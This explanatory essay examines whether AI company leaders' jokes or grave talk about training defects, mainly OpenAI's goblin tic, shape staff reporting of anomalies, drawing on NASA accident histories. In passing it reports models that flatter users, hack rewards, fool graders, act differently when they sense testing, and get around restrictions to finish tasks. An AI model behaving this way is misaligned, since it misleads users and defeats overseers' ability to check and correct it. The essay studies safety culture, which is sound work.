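# How AI Company Leaders' Public Talk about Model Defects Affects Internal Safety Culture

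## Training defects, internal reports and the language of safety culture

A training defect is an unintended behaviour that an AI model has learned from its training data or rewards. Some defects are dangerous, many are only irritating, and a few are funny. When one becomes public, the company's leaders may joke about it, treat it as a grave warning, or publish a long technical account. Their employees read these responses. They may also be the first to see the next defect, perhaps in a single strange sentence, and will decide whether to tell anyone. Whether the way leaders talk in public affects that decision is a question about safety culture, which has been studied for longer in nuclear power, aviation and medicine than in AI.

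### How training instils behaviour nobody asked for

A chatbot begins as a base model, which has learned to continue text by processing a very large amount of it. Developers then train it further to make it useful. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of a faulty ChatGPT update, describes two stages of this training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, and developers rate them with reward signals and update the model to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

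A reward signal is a score, and developers combine several of them, with different weights, for correctness, helpfulness, safety and user approval. A score for one quality also rewards whatever comes with it. In a hypothetical example, a flattering reply loses 2 points on the main signal and gains 3 on user approval. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the total falls by 1 point (−1.6 + 0.6), and training discourages flattery. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the total rises by half a point (−1 + 1.5), and training encourages flattery, though nobody intended it to. OpenAI believes something like this happened in April 2025, when a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery.

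A habit that training rewards in one setting can also spread to others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how this happens, using the relatively harmless example of OpenAI models that began mentioning goblins in their metaphors. Developers reward a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers happen to contain a verbal tic. The tic then appears more often in the answers the model generates during training. When developers reuse some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, the model becomes still more likely to produce the tic, including in conversations where the original reward never applied.

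### Why the first sign may be an oddity

Tests before release can miss training defects because they measure only what someone thought to measure. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues list three weaknesses in the usual tests of large language models (LLMs) in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The tests cover too few of the ways people use a model, they rely on prompts chosen to be difficult or hostile, and models sometimes infer that they are being tested and behave differently. Developers may therefore learn of a new misbehaviour only after release.

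As a remedy, Williams and colleagues propose taking the openings of real conversations, having the unreleased model write the next reply, and searching the results for problems. They found that this would have exposed "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.1 before release. They class it as a new form of reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. The method is a real improvement, but its predictions can still be far off. For the later GPT-5.4, it predicted calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 turns, but the rate after release was 35.2 per 100,000.

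Even the higher figure is about one turn in 2,800, which hardly any employee would spot by chance. But anyone who reads the model's output all day has a fair chance of noticing a stylistic tic, whether or not a test for it exists. OpenAI has its staff look for such problems in hands-on sessions that it calls "vibe checks". Before the April 2025 update, the formal tests looked good and the trial users seemed happy, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI, which had no release test for sycophancy, launched the update and began to withdraw it within days. The testers' unease was better evidence than the formal tests or the user trial, but it was not quantified.

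AI systems now help find defects in models. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes AI judges that look for conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then work out whether the model was at fault. Such conversations were roughly twice as likely to contain breaches of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. In one case, the judges found a model that ended almost every message with the same offer of further help for eight turns running, though a single offer would not have bothered anyone. The judges also score each problem's severity from 0 to 7, but someone still has to act on the score.

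### The path of a report

An anomaly is any unexpected model behaviour that someone notices before anyone knows whether it matters. For example, an engineer testing an unreleased coding model might see it thank the compiler, then see it do so again the next day.

An employee who has *noticed* an anomaly must first decide whether to *mention* it. That takes little effort. She can remark on it over lunch or post a screenshot in a chat channel, where it gets some laughing emojis and scrolls out of sight. For the company to have a lasting record, someone has to *log* the anomaly, with examples and an owner. Logging takes perhaps a quarter of an hour away from the work she is paid for, so it is harder to decide to do, and many anomalies that get mentioned are probably never logged.

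Someone else makes the third decision when they *triage* the log, ranking her entry against every other open problem. An entry about a polite coding model starts near the bottom. If it isn't dropped, researchers *investigate* by comparing training runs, reward signals and data, and they must choose when to stop. They may find a harmless quirk of style, or a reward that favours looking helpful over getting the code right. The *fix* can address the cause or only the symptom. An instruction telling the model not to thank compilers is quick to write but leaves the faulty reward in place. Last, the company may *disclose* the problem, ideally through a post-mortem, a written account of what went wrong, why, and what was changed. Leaders usually make their jokes or solemn remarks at this stage, when someone else at the company may be looking at the next anomaly.

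Hospital research offers the closest look at how people first decide whether to raise a concern. *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out* (Dixon-Woods, Aveling and colleagues, 2022) drew on 165 interviews with staff at three hospitals in two countries. Staff had little trouble deciding about blatant harm. They hesitated when a series of minor events seemed wrong only when taken together, as is the case with many training defects. Their decisions were influenced by how certain they were, whether the problem lay in a system or in someone's conduct, how forgivable it seemed, and how normal it had become locally. They also asked themselves whether it was their place to raise it. One staff member watched a doctor put in a chest drain while the patient seemed to be in excruciating pain, but kept quiet because they had never put one in themselves.

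These findings suggest that staff at an AI company could be either more or less willing to report a model defect. Dixon-Woods and colleagues found that staff were generally more comfortable raising system faults than colleagues' behaviour, and a defect in a model looks like a system fault. But a colleague designed the reward behind it, so reporting the defect may feel like reporting that colleague. An engineer who knows nothing about reward design may also feel as unqualified as the onlooker at the chest drain. Applying the findings to AI companies is an inference, and the interviews covered only staff who volunteered.

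Formal channels may be less useful for reporting the compiler anomaly than one would expect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, highly for committing to a process for anonymous reports and to protection from retaliation, with a route to the board when a report concerns the officer in charge. Microsoft has comparable channels. Both companies' commitments concern compliance with their own safety frameworks, and the engineer has odd model behavior to report rather than a violation.

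### The vocabulary of safety culture

*Safety culture* is the set of shared beliefs and habits that determine how an organisation treats hazards. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safety Culture Policy Statement* stresses a commitment by leaders and individuals to emphasise safety over competing goals. In a restaurant kitchen with a good safety culture, a cook who spills oil mops it up at once, even when orders are waiting, and nobody finds this unusual.

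*Safety climate* is how much priority staff believe safety really has relative to other goals at a given time. Organisations usually measure it by survey. The National Safety Council, an American safety organisation, describes climate as a snapshot of the culture that can weaken when production pressure rises. For example, cooks in a restaurant may decide on a busy Saturday night that mopping the floor can wait.

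*Leader signalling* is the process by which staff infer what is valued from what leaders say, do and ignore. In *Measuring and Improving Safety Climate in Different Industries*, Zohar (2016) describes workers asking themselves whether Joe was rewarded for meeting a deadline although he violated some safety rules. A supervisor who asks about the schedule every morning but never about the guard rail signals to the crew that the schedule matters more.

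*Psychological safety* is the belief within a team that speaking up will not bring punishment or humiliation. A new cook who has it can tell the head chef, in front of everyone, that the fish smells wrong. Boston University's *Psychological Safety*, which uses Harvard professor Amy Edmondson's definition, quotes her as saying that it differs from group cohesiveness, which can make people less willing to disagree.

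*Just culture* is a policy of not punishing honest error while still holding people to account for recklessness. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who wrote an influential paper on the idea, uses driving to explain it in PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007). A driver who drifts over the speed limit has made an error, while a drunk driver has been reckless and deserves punishment whether or not he hits anyone. Marx recommends coaching for at-risk behaviour, which falls between the two and involves taking a shortcut that someone has persuaded himself is fine.

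*Normalization of deviance* is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for the gradual acceptance of a departure from standards because nothing bad has happened yet. For example, a family takes the battery out of a smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast, and after a year without a fire, the silent alarm seems normal. This can happen even when people report problems. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind*, a paper on drift in health care, describes workplaces where staff reported the warning signs but the poor practice continued.

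A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as a brick landing a metre from a passer-by. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that near misses are often early signs of later failures, and that anyone auditing an AI company should check whether its culture encourages people to look for hidden faults. Near misses can be harder to recognise in a model's behaviour than in the case of the brick. If a model thanks compilers, for example, someone must investigate to find out whether that was a near miss at all.

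### Tone, disclosure and the treatment of people

*Public framing* means the words, tone and labels that a company's leaders use to describe a defect to outsiders. *Light framing* presents the defect as funny, charming or trivial, and *grave framing* presents it as serious or as a warning. "Light" and "grave" refer only to tone.

How much a company discloses is separate from the tone it takes. OpenAI's goblin post is full of jokes but also identifies the reward that caused the habit, and its account of the sycophancy update is both serious and detailed. A company can also sound serious while disclosing little, by announcing only that it takes an issue extremely seriously, has addressed it, and will not comment further.

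The other is how the company treats the people involved: the employee who raised the problem, the one who designed the faulty reward, and the one who saw something and let it go. A chief executive can laugh at the model in public and still thank the employee who raised the problem by name at the next staff meeting. Another can write a sombre public letter while that employee's manager gives her duller work, which her colleagues see but outsiders don't.

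Suppose a company jokes about a defect, publishes a full explanation of its cause and rewards whoever found it. If reports then increase, the joke may have contributed nothing, or may even have done some harm that the reward offset.

### The causal question

The question is whether the way leaders talk publicly about a defect affects how often staff report the next anomaly and how thoroughly investigators examine it. The relevant comparison is between two copies of one company, with the same defect, the same post-mortem and the same treatment of staff, where leaders joke about the defect in public in one copy and describe it gravely in the other.

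The measure for the first effect is the *reporting rate*:

reporting rate = anomalies that staff report ÷ anomalies that staff notice or could detect

A company can count the anomalies its staff report but can only guess at the total. Thirty reports in a month might be half of 60 anomalies or a tenth of 300. A rise in reports may mean that staff have become more forthcoming, or just that the new model is worse. Investigation needs a separate measure, because a leader's joke about a defect could plausibly prompt staff to send in more screenshots while persuading whoever triages them that none is urgent.

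Leaders presumably joke most readily about defects that already look harmless, and staff would probably spend less effort on those whatever the leaders said, so the jokes may not be what reduces the effort. The effect of a joke may also vary within a company. PSNet's *Culture of Safety* (2019), a primer for hospitals, stresses that perceptions of safety culture can differ widely between units of one organisation, and a safety research team may take a joke quite differently from a product team close to a launch.

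No known study has measured how leaders' public tone about model defects affects staff inside an AI company. There are three competing views. One is that when leaders talk lightly about defects, staff learn to see oddities as trivial and let the next anomaly pass. Another is that a relaxed tone makes it easier to raise a half-formed suspicion, so staff report more and more of those reports prove useful. The third is that public tone hardly matters, because staff respond to what the company rewards, what its rules require and how much time their schedule allows.

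## OpenAI's goblin episode

In late 2025, OpenAI's models began calling things goblins. According to Mother Jones (2026), one user got a "sensible little goblin" and another was told that ovens are "filthy little goblins". The habit was a training defect that did almost no harm. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joked about it publicly, and the company published a detailed account of the cause. The episode is therefore an unusually clear example of a leader speaking lightly about a defect, but it provides limited evidence of how such talk affects safety culture.

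### From a few goblins to a pattern

OpenAI released GPT-5.1, one of the models behind ChatGPT, in November 2025. Users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking its responses for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include both words in the check. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. A word can rise by 175% and still be rare, for example by going from 4 responses in every 10,000 to 11. The company thought the increases did not look especially alarming.

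The researcher's half-formed suspicion was easier to pursue than most because an investigation into verbal tics was already under way. A colleague only had to add two search terms, and nobody had to argue that goblins mattered. Without that investigation, the suspicion might well have gone no further than a remark at lunch.

GPT-5.4 followed in March 2026. By then some users were complaining that the word appeared in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*. OpenAI's staff had noticed the increase too, and they ran a second analysis, which linked most of the mentions to Nerdy, one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Its instructions told the model to be playful, undercut pretension and avoid self-seriousness. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, a rate per response about 78 times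 as high as in all other responses. A trend picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly. The staff began to suspect the training behind the personalities.

Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem* (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart of how goblin mentions changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They rose by 3,881.4% in Nerdy responses, to almost 40 times their earlier level. They also rose by 737.3% in the Quirky personality and 452.9% in Cynical, but hardly changed in Professional and Efficient.

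### How the reward spread the habit

OpenAI's researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare answers that the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give the answers with these words a higher score. For example, an answer that attributed a crash to a little goblin in the date parser would tend to score higher than one that attributed it to an error there. The designers had wanted playfulness, and creature metaphors were an easy way for the model to score well on it.

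This explains the goblins in Nerdy responses but not those elsewhere, because OpenAI had applied the reward only alongside the Nerdy instructions. The researchers therefore tracked how often creature words appeared during training, with and without those instructions. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

OpenAI attributes this to the feedback loop outlined earlier, in which developers use some of the model's own answers, including ones with the tic, as examples for supervised fine-tuning. When researchers searched the fine-tuning data for the next model, GPT-5.5, they found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. They also found suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

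The evidence for this loop is good but circumstantial. OpenAI does not describe training otherwise identical models with and without the reward. Mentions of goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4 after the company retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, but removing the source of two thirds of them would have that effect whether or not the loop existed. GPT-5.5 is stronger evidence because it never had a Nerdy option and still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. It is a little puzzling that the habit spread so evenly in training while Professional responses barely changed. Presumably an instruction to sound professional suppresses the habit without removing it.

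### Too late for GPT-5.5

Once OpenAI knew the cause, it removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, and employees who tested it in Codex immediately noticed its tendency to mention goblins. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked it to draw a unicorn out of text characters, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* points out that the result looked a lot more like a goblin. To contain the problem, OpenAI added a line about creatures to the model's standing instructions in Codex.

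The delay happened at least partly because staff measured the habit in November and judged it minor. They were right if the test was harm to users. But the goblins mattered because of their cause, a reward that had effects far outside the setting it was designed for, and nobody could have identified that cause from the goblins alone. Even a thorough search in November might have missed it, because the clue that revealed it in March, the concentration of goblins in Nerdy responses, was probably much fainter before the fortyfold rise.

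Mentions of goblins were no more harmful in March than in November, but they were more frequent and more people were complaining about them. If they had stayed rare, OpenAI would probably never have investigated a second time, and the faulty reward could have stayed in use.

### The jokes and the post-mortem

The public learned of all this through the line OpenAI had added to Codex's instructions for GPT-5.5. The company had posted the instructions on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and outsiders read them. The line instructed the model to never "talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or any other creature unless the user's question clearly called for it. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, quoted the line on 28 April 2026, and Wired reported on it the same day. Gizmodo's *Never Talk About Goblins* noted that it appeared twice.

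OpenAI did not reply to Gizmodo's request for comment that night, but Nick Pash, an OpenAI employee who works on Codex, discussed the instruction on X. Barron Roth, a product manager at Google, had posted a search of his chat logs in which an AI agent kept saying "goblin". Pash told him that this was "indeed one of the reasons" for the instruction. He also posted about "goblin mode", which users were already joking about. When some people suspected a publicity stunt, he denied it.

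Altman made his best-known goblin joke on the same day, in a meme on X suggesting that GPT-6 would come with "extra goblins". TechRadar's *Sam Altman just dropped a big hint that GPT-6 is coming soon* (2026) treated it mainly as product news. In another post that week, Altman wrote that Codex was having "a ChatGPT moment", then corrected himself: "I meant a goblin moment, sorry." In May, he joked that naming the next model "goblin" would be "almost worth it" to make everyone happy, Lee reported in the Korean outlet DigitalToday. These jokes make light of the defect and present it as something users might want more of.

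OpenAI published its post-mortem on 29 April, the day after the "extra goblins" meme. Like the meme, the post is funny, and parts of it resemble the Nerdy personality's writing. In one heading, OpenAI promises to solve "the goblin mystery", and it gives readers who want to "let the creatures run free" a command that removes the ban from Codex. The post ends seriously, with the lesson that rewards can shape a model in ways nobody expects and that a company needs to be able to investigate strange behaviour quickly. The most interesting remark for safety culture is in a picture caption, where OpenAI wrote that the goblins were "funny at first" but that "the increasing number of employee reports became concerning".

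Most journalists were amused, but others drew serious conclusions. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) ends with a plea to "Keep AI weird". The Decoder saw a deeper problem in how companies train AI, and the Wall Street Journal, quoted in Slashdot's *ChatGPT Became So Obsessed With Goblins That OpenAI Had to Intervene*, took the episode as a reminder that AI companies are "sometimes baffled" by their own models. This coverage is weak evidence about employees, because the journalists had a full explanation in front of them and an employee who notices the next anomaly will not.

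### Curious inquiry or a failure of control

On a generous reading, the episode shows a healthy safety culture. Colleagues took one researcher's hunch seriously enough to measure it. Staff reports accumulated and led to action. The investigators traced the habit to a reward and built new tools for auditing model behaviour, and the company then published an account of its mistake.

Outside researchers have already made use of that openness. *Where the goblins came from* gave them a documented example of a habit spreading beyond its original setting. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a paper on how fine-tuned habits carry over between contexts, includes a goblin experiment whose prompts borrow the opening of the Nerdy instructions and the wording of the creature ban. In another experiment, on cheating, a small model learned to code while receiving the same reward for fooling the grader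 as for solving the problem. The researchers evidently think a comic habit can help explain more serious defects.

The timing of OpenAI's post weakens the generous reading. Engadget's impression was that the company felt it had to explain itself because so many people were talking about goblins. The investigation clearly began before this public attention, since OpenAI had retired the Nerdy personality in March, but it is unclear whether OpenAI would have published the post without it. *Be Transparent Only If Asked* (Pearl, 2026) describes OpenAI's stricter September 2026 framework, under which the company aims to disclose misbehaviour sooner, even before it has explained or fixed it.

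Christoph Riedl, a professor of computer science and information systems at Northeastern University, sees the episode as a failure of control. He told Northeastern Global News that AI companies are in a "pressure cooker", with new models to release and limited capacity to test them. A company commits a whole data centre to training a model for months, has little influence over what happens once training starts, and finds out about any unwanted habit months later. GPT-5.5 fits this description well. Riedl thinks we are lucky when the result is goblins rather than, say, information about chemical weapons.

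Mother Jones is harsher and objects that OpenAI is pushing for less regulation while admitting that it is still learning how its models work. Both the magazine and Northeastern Global News bring up Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, which repeatedly raised baseless claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. The comparison is a poor one for this purpose because xAI blamed an employee's unauthorised modification, whereas the goblins came from training that OpenAI had approved.

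Critics on AI forums complained that the fix was superficial. *The goblins are the paperclips*, a post from the week after OpenAI's, says it amounted to asking the model nicely. This is a fair criticism of the fix for GPT-5.5, since the instruction hides the habit without removing it, which is why OpenAI could offer users a command to bring the goblins back. It is less fair for later models, because OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But that filter doesn't address other tics. If developers keep fine-tuning models on other models' answers, another tic could spread in the same way, and OpenAI would depend on its new auditing tools to catch it.

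The forum post argues more convincingly that people noticed this defect because it involved a single noun, which anyone can spot and a text search can count. A reward might just as easily change how often a model uses its tools, or how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy, and no user would post a screenshot of either change. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how well OpenAI's staff would handle a less visible defect.

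Both readings are largely right. OpenAI's staff investigated well once the goblins bothered them, but its training process still let the defect into another model. The claim that the company used a funny story to hide a failure of control is less convincing, because OpenAI's own post disclosed the most damaging fact, that GPT-5.5 began training before anyone had found the cause.

### What the order of events rules out

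The safety researcher made the request in November. Staff and users noticed the surge around March, and employees reported the goblins in GPT-5.5 before the company released it in late April. Altman's "extra goblins" meme came on 28 April, after nearly all of this, so his public jokes cannot have prompted or discouraged those reports.

The picture caption doesn't show that amusement is harmless to reporting, even if the goblins were funny at first and employees reported them anyway. It doesn't identify who was laughing or whether any of them were managers. It also gives no number of reports, and a larger number wouldn't settle the question because there were more goblins to report. For example, if staff noticed 20 goblins in one month and reported 10, then later noticed 200 and reported 30, reports would triple while the reporting rate fell from 50% to 15%.

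Altman's jokes may not reflect how people at OpenAI treat each other's concerns. TechRadar calls the informality of his GPT-6 tease part of the company's culture, but it is describing how OpenAI talks about upcoming products. A manager may respond quite differently to an engineer who reports a strange output. Pash's posts are also weak evidence of how staff treat concerns internally, because he was joking in public at around the same time as his chief executive and may have been following Altman's lead or just enjoying a popular meme.

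The jokes could only have affected the reporting of things staff noticed afterwards. Someone who had laughed at the meme might have been quicker to share the next odd output, or quicker to dismiss it. Psychologists have run experiments on how humour changes judgments of severity. OpenAI missed warnings from May 2026 onwards, after the jokes, but that timing is not evidence that the jokes were the cause.

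## The view that light public talk teaches staff to let anomalies pass

Someone who thinks Altman's goblin jokes did harm need not believe that anyone at OpenAI is careless. The worry is that sensible, busy people pick up their leaders' tone, adjust their behaviour a little, and miss something important as a result. At its strongest, the argument has six steps:

1. Staff cannot directly observe how much their company wants to hear about odd model behaviour.
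2. They infer it from what their leaders say, do and ignore.
3. When a leader jokes in public about a training defect, staff conclude that defects of that kind are minor.
4. Reporting an anomaly takes time, and whoever reports it loses some standing if it turns out to be nothing.
5. Staff therefore raise fewer borderline anomalies, though they still report anything alarming.
6. Most of the anomalies they let pass do no visible harm, so these come to seem normal, and the next one has to be stranger before anyone thinks it odd.

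If joking discourages reports, it should first discourage reports of borderline anomalies, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an engineer values catching a real defect at 100 points and counts the effort of reporting an anomaly as 4. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that the anomaly matters, the expected benefit is 5 points and she reports it. If a joke lowers her estimate to 3%, the benefit falls to 3 points and she doesn't report it. Had she started at 50%, she would have reported it with or without the joke. The argument therefore applies to faint anomalies, as the goblins were at first.

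### How staff work out what matters

Decades of research, much of it by the psychologist Dov Zohar, support the idea that staff infer priorities from their managers. *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate* (Zohar and Luria, 2005) starts from the fact that safety competes with speed and cost every working day. A factory's procedures seldom cover every situation and sometimes contradict each other, so workers look for a pattern in what managers do, such as dealing with safety problems only when production is on schedule. An earlier study of army units by Zohar and Luria found that safety climate was better where supervisors more often chose safety when it conflicted with the mission.

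Zohar and Luria's account is good evidence that staff infer priorities, but weaker evidence that they infer them from jokes. In that account, workers give little weight to managers' formal declarations and go by what managers do, and a meme on X is only words. Workers also need a clear and stable pattern, not an isolated act, to infer priorities. The "extra goblins" meme would therefore have to be one of many such jokes, probably alongside anomaly reports that nobody followed up.

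A defender of the argument can reply that staff may see an unguarded joke as better evidence of what the boss really thinks than a formal declaration. Staff discount the declaration that safety comes first because every chief executive makes it. This reply is plausible, but Zohar and Luria did not test it.

A chief executive also has little direct contact with most staff. Zohar and Luria found that the company-wide climate affected workers' behaviour only through the climate of their own work group, which depends on the immediate supervisor. People give more weight to frequent, immediate consequences, such as a supervisor's daily praise, criticism and shift assignments, than to rare, slow ones, such as pay rises and annual reviews. Zohar's field experiments therefore targeted supervisors. If the same holds at an AI company, a chief executive's joke will do the most harm when a team lead repeats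 it in reply to an employee's report.

### Challenger and the O-rings

The claim that oddities come to seem normal has the most famous evidence, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after a joint sealed by rubber O-rings failed in one of its booster rockets. NASA's designers had not expected hot gas to damage the O-rings, but it had eroded them on one flight after another.

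Vaughan, who coined the term "normalization of deviance" in her study of this accident, argues in *System Effects* that each decision to keep flying made sense to the people who made it. When a flight with damage was followed by flights with less or none, engineers became convinced that they had solved the problem. Some damage was worse than any they had seen, but they did not expect it to recur because the conditions had been so unusual. Eventually erosion became so common that they took it as a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted.

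In January 1985, for instance, a shuttle launched after three exceptionally cold nights on the pad. Engineers later found that hot gas had eroded the first O-ring in a joint and reached the second, its backup. They realised they needed data on cold weather. But the backup was undamaged and such cold was rare in Florida, so the work was put off. When the cold returned a year later, on the eve of Challenger's launch, they still had no test data.

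NASA's paperwork changed along with these judgements. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of a second shuttle, describes how NASA first classed the joint as high-risk, then moved it to a lower category because it had a backup. In the month before Challenger's launch, NASA closed the matter in its problem-reporting system. One manager described the prevailing view as "we were just eroding rubber O-rings". The word "just" is the closest thing to light talk in the Challenger case, and it expressed a judgement that managers had already reached.

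Vaughan stresses that everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring problem before the Challenger disaster, and the booster engineers documented their growing concern. The case is strong evidence that an organisation's idea of what counts as an anomaly can shift. But it is evidence against the claim that the shift has to begin with staff reporting less, because NASA received the reports and came to accept the problem.

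### Columbia and the foam

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had hit the left wing. NASA's design requirements prohibited the tank from shedding debris like this, and early in the programme engineers considered foam loss dangerous. But shuttles kept landing safely with foam damage, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced how NASA's language about foam loss softened.

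NASA had to resolve an "In-Flight Anomaly", or show that it was harmless, before the next launch. In 1992 a large piece of foam caused the biggest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history. One NASA office closed its anomaly by calling the damage an "accepted flight risk", while another decided that foam was not a safety issue. The following year, managers closed two more anomalies partly because the foam was "in-family", NASA's term for a problem it had seen before and believed it understood. The board described the handling of debris by then as "increasingly casual", and found "in-family" a strange term for something that violated the design requirements.

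In October 2002, three months before Columbia's last launch, a piece of foam about a foot long came off and damaged one of the boosters. Analysts who studied the launch pictures recommended treating it as an In-Flight Anomaly. Managers instead classified it as an "action", a less serious category, with a deadline that was later moved to after Columbia's flight. NASA's rules did not require anyone to discuss an open action at the next flight readiness review, and the documents for Columbia's review contain no discussion of the foam.

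NASA's safety office had estimated a 99% probability that foam would not come off the same part of the tank again. The board counted seven such losses in the 72 flights with usable pictures, or about one in ten. Two had gone unnoticed until the board asked NASA to review its old film. Those two are the best evidence from this case that anomalies went unreported, but poor film review explains them at least as well as a change in attitude does.

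The label "action" had consequences because rules came with it. A joke on X comes with no such rules, but it might still matter if it made someone at an AI company more inclined to choose the milder label.

Managers' informal language was closer to light framing. A week after Columbia's launch, a flight director e-mailed the commander and pilot about the foam strike. Spaceflight Now's *Foam strike email to shuttle commander released* (2003) reproduces the e-mail in full. He called the strike "not even worth mentioning", except that a reporter might ask about it. The commander's cheerful reply included a pun and a smiley. The flight director's tone was casual, but he was passing on what he took to be the experts' view. His e-mail also did not end concern on the ground. Some engineers worried about the wing until the day before landing, and managers blocked their efforts to get satellite pictures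 of it.

NASA also had a silly word, "popcorning", for the loss of popcorn-sized pieces of foam from the tank. After a bad case in 1997 left 308 marks on the shuttle, NASA opened an In-Flight Anomaly and began a series of nine flight tests. The fix failed and NASA eventually accepted the risk, but the silly name had not prevented a serious investigation.

A screensaver is better evidence that people can laugh at a signal and still absorb it. NASA headquarters sent managers one that counted down to 19 February 2004, the launch date for an important part of the International Space Station. The board found that the screensaver amused employees, who thought the date impossible, but also reinforced the message that headquarters cared about the date. Headquarters was also sending that message through monthly briefings on the days of margin left in the schedule and approval for work over the holidays.

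In April 2002 NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, had also urged employees in a memo to recommit themselves to "our core value of safety", according to an editorial in the trade magazine ISHN. Staff seem to have given more weight to the schedule. Zohar's theory would predict this, but it is a problem for the view that leaders' tone strongly affects staff. If a serious appeal had so little effect at NASA, there would need to be some particular reason for light talk to have much effect elsewhere.

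The board's general conclusions agree closely with Vaughan's but don't independently confirm them. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), she largely wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents. The history of the foam labels is more independent, since it rests on NASA's own documents.

### Starliner and the missing mishap

A more recent NASA case links the choice of a label to concern about reputation. In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the International Space Station on a test flight. Several thrusters failed on the approach, and the crew temporarily lost full control before recovering enough thrusters to dock. Starliner returned empty, and the astronauts came home on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

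NASA did not declare a mishap until 19 February 2026, when it released an independent investigation. Under its rules, an event is a Type A mishap, the most serious kind, if it causes $2 million or more in damage and mission costs or an unexpected loss of controlled flight. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) puts the cost at about $200 million, or 100 times the threshold. When NASA made the declaration, its administrator, Jared Isaacman, said he was not comparing the flight to the loss of Challenger or Columbia.

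In a letter to staff that day, quoted by NASASpaceflight (2026), Isaacman attributed the delay partly to concern for the programme's reputation. "Pretending unpleasant situations did not occur teaches the wrong lessons," he wrote. This is about as close as a senior official has come to endorsing the argument that light public talk does harm. But Isaacman had been in the job for only two months and was judging decisions made under his predecessors.

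The investigators instead emphasized three root causes, which The Space Review's *We failed them* lists as NASA's hands-off management of the contract, Boeing's weak systems engineering, and a culture that accepted extra risk in order to have two spacecraft suppliers. They did recommend the mishap classification, warning that without it "transparency, trust, and institutional learning are compromised". One reason was that a declared mishap goes into NASA's databases, where other engineers can find it. NASA's outside safety panel added that an early declaration would have made it much clearer who was to decide how the crew got home.

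The investigators' 66 interviews also partly support the claim that speaking up is difficult. Interviewees described managers and Boeing staff who presented data so optimistically that it felt like lobbying, which discouraged dissent. One compared arguing the other side to "pushing a rock uphill". People still argued, and several remembered yelling in the meetings. Much as with Challenger, the main problem was what managers did with concerns they had already heard.

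Starliner's history also shows how treating one fault lightly can lead people to treat the next one the same way. Thrusters had failed on both earlier test flights, in 2019 and 2022. According to Isaacman, the investigations often stopped at the immediate cause, applied a fix, or accepted the fault as an unexplained anomaly. An AI company would be doing much the same if it told its model not to mention goblins and didn't investigate further.

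### The complaint about AI companies

Similar criticisms of AI companies are mostly about calm or cheerful talk, and only incidentally about jokes. One example followed OpenAI's report *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026. OpenAI had found that an unreleased model, built to work alone for long periods, sometimes got around its restrictions to finish a task. The company paused internal access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training, added monitoring that could interrupt it, and then restored limited access.

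Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI as thezvi, praised OpenAI for the pause and for its candour. He described the report's tone as professional throughout, but was bothered by a "missing mood, a failure to realize the gravity of the situation". He thinks people have become numb to models misbehaving. They now expect it and respond only when it gets in the way of using the models. He thinks OpenAI mostly got better at catching the model's attempts without removing what drives them, and he compares patching such problems one at a time to sitting on a time bomb.

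His diagnosis is very close to normalization of deviance, and it does not depend on humor. If he is right, framing is good when it conveys how serious a defect is, and a calm technical report can fail to do that as easily as a meme can.

Mowshowitz says that OpenAI kept the report off its official account because it feared people would see it as self-promotional hype, and he accepts that the concern may have been real. Dean Ball, writing on OpenAI's behalf, said the answer was "neither alarmism nor complacency". Mowshowitz replied that some alarm is warranted.

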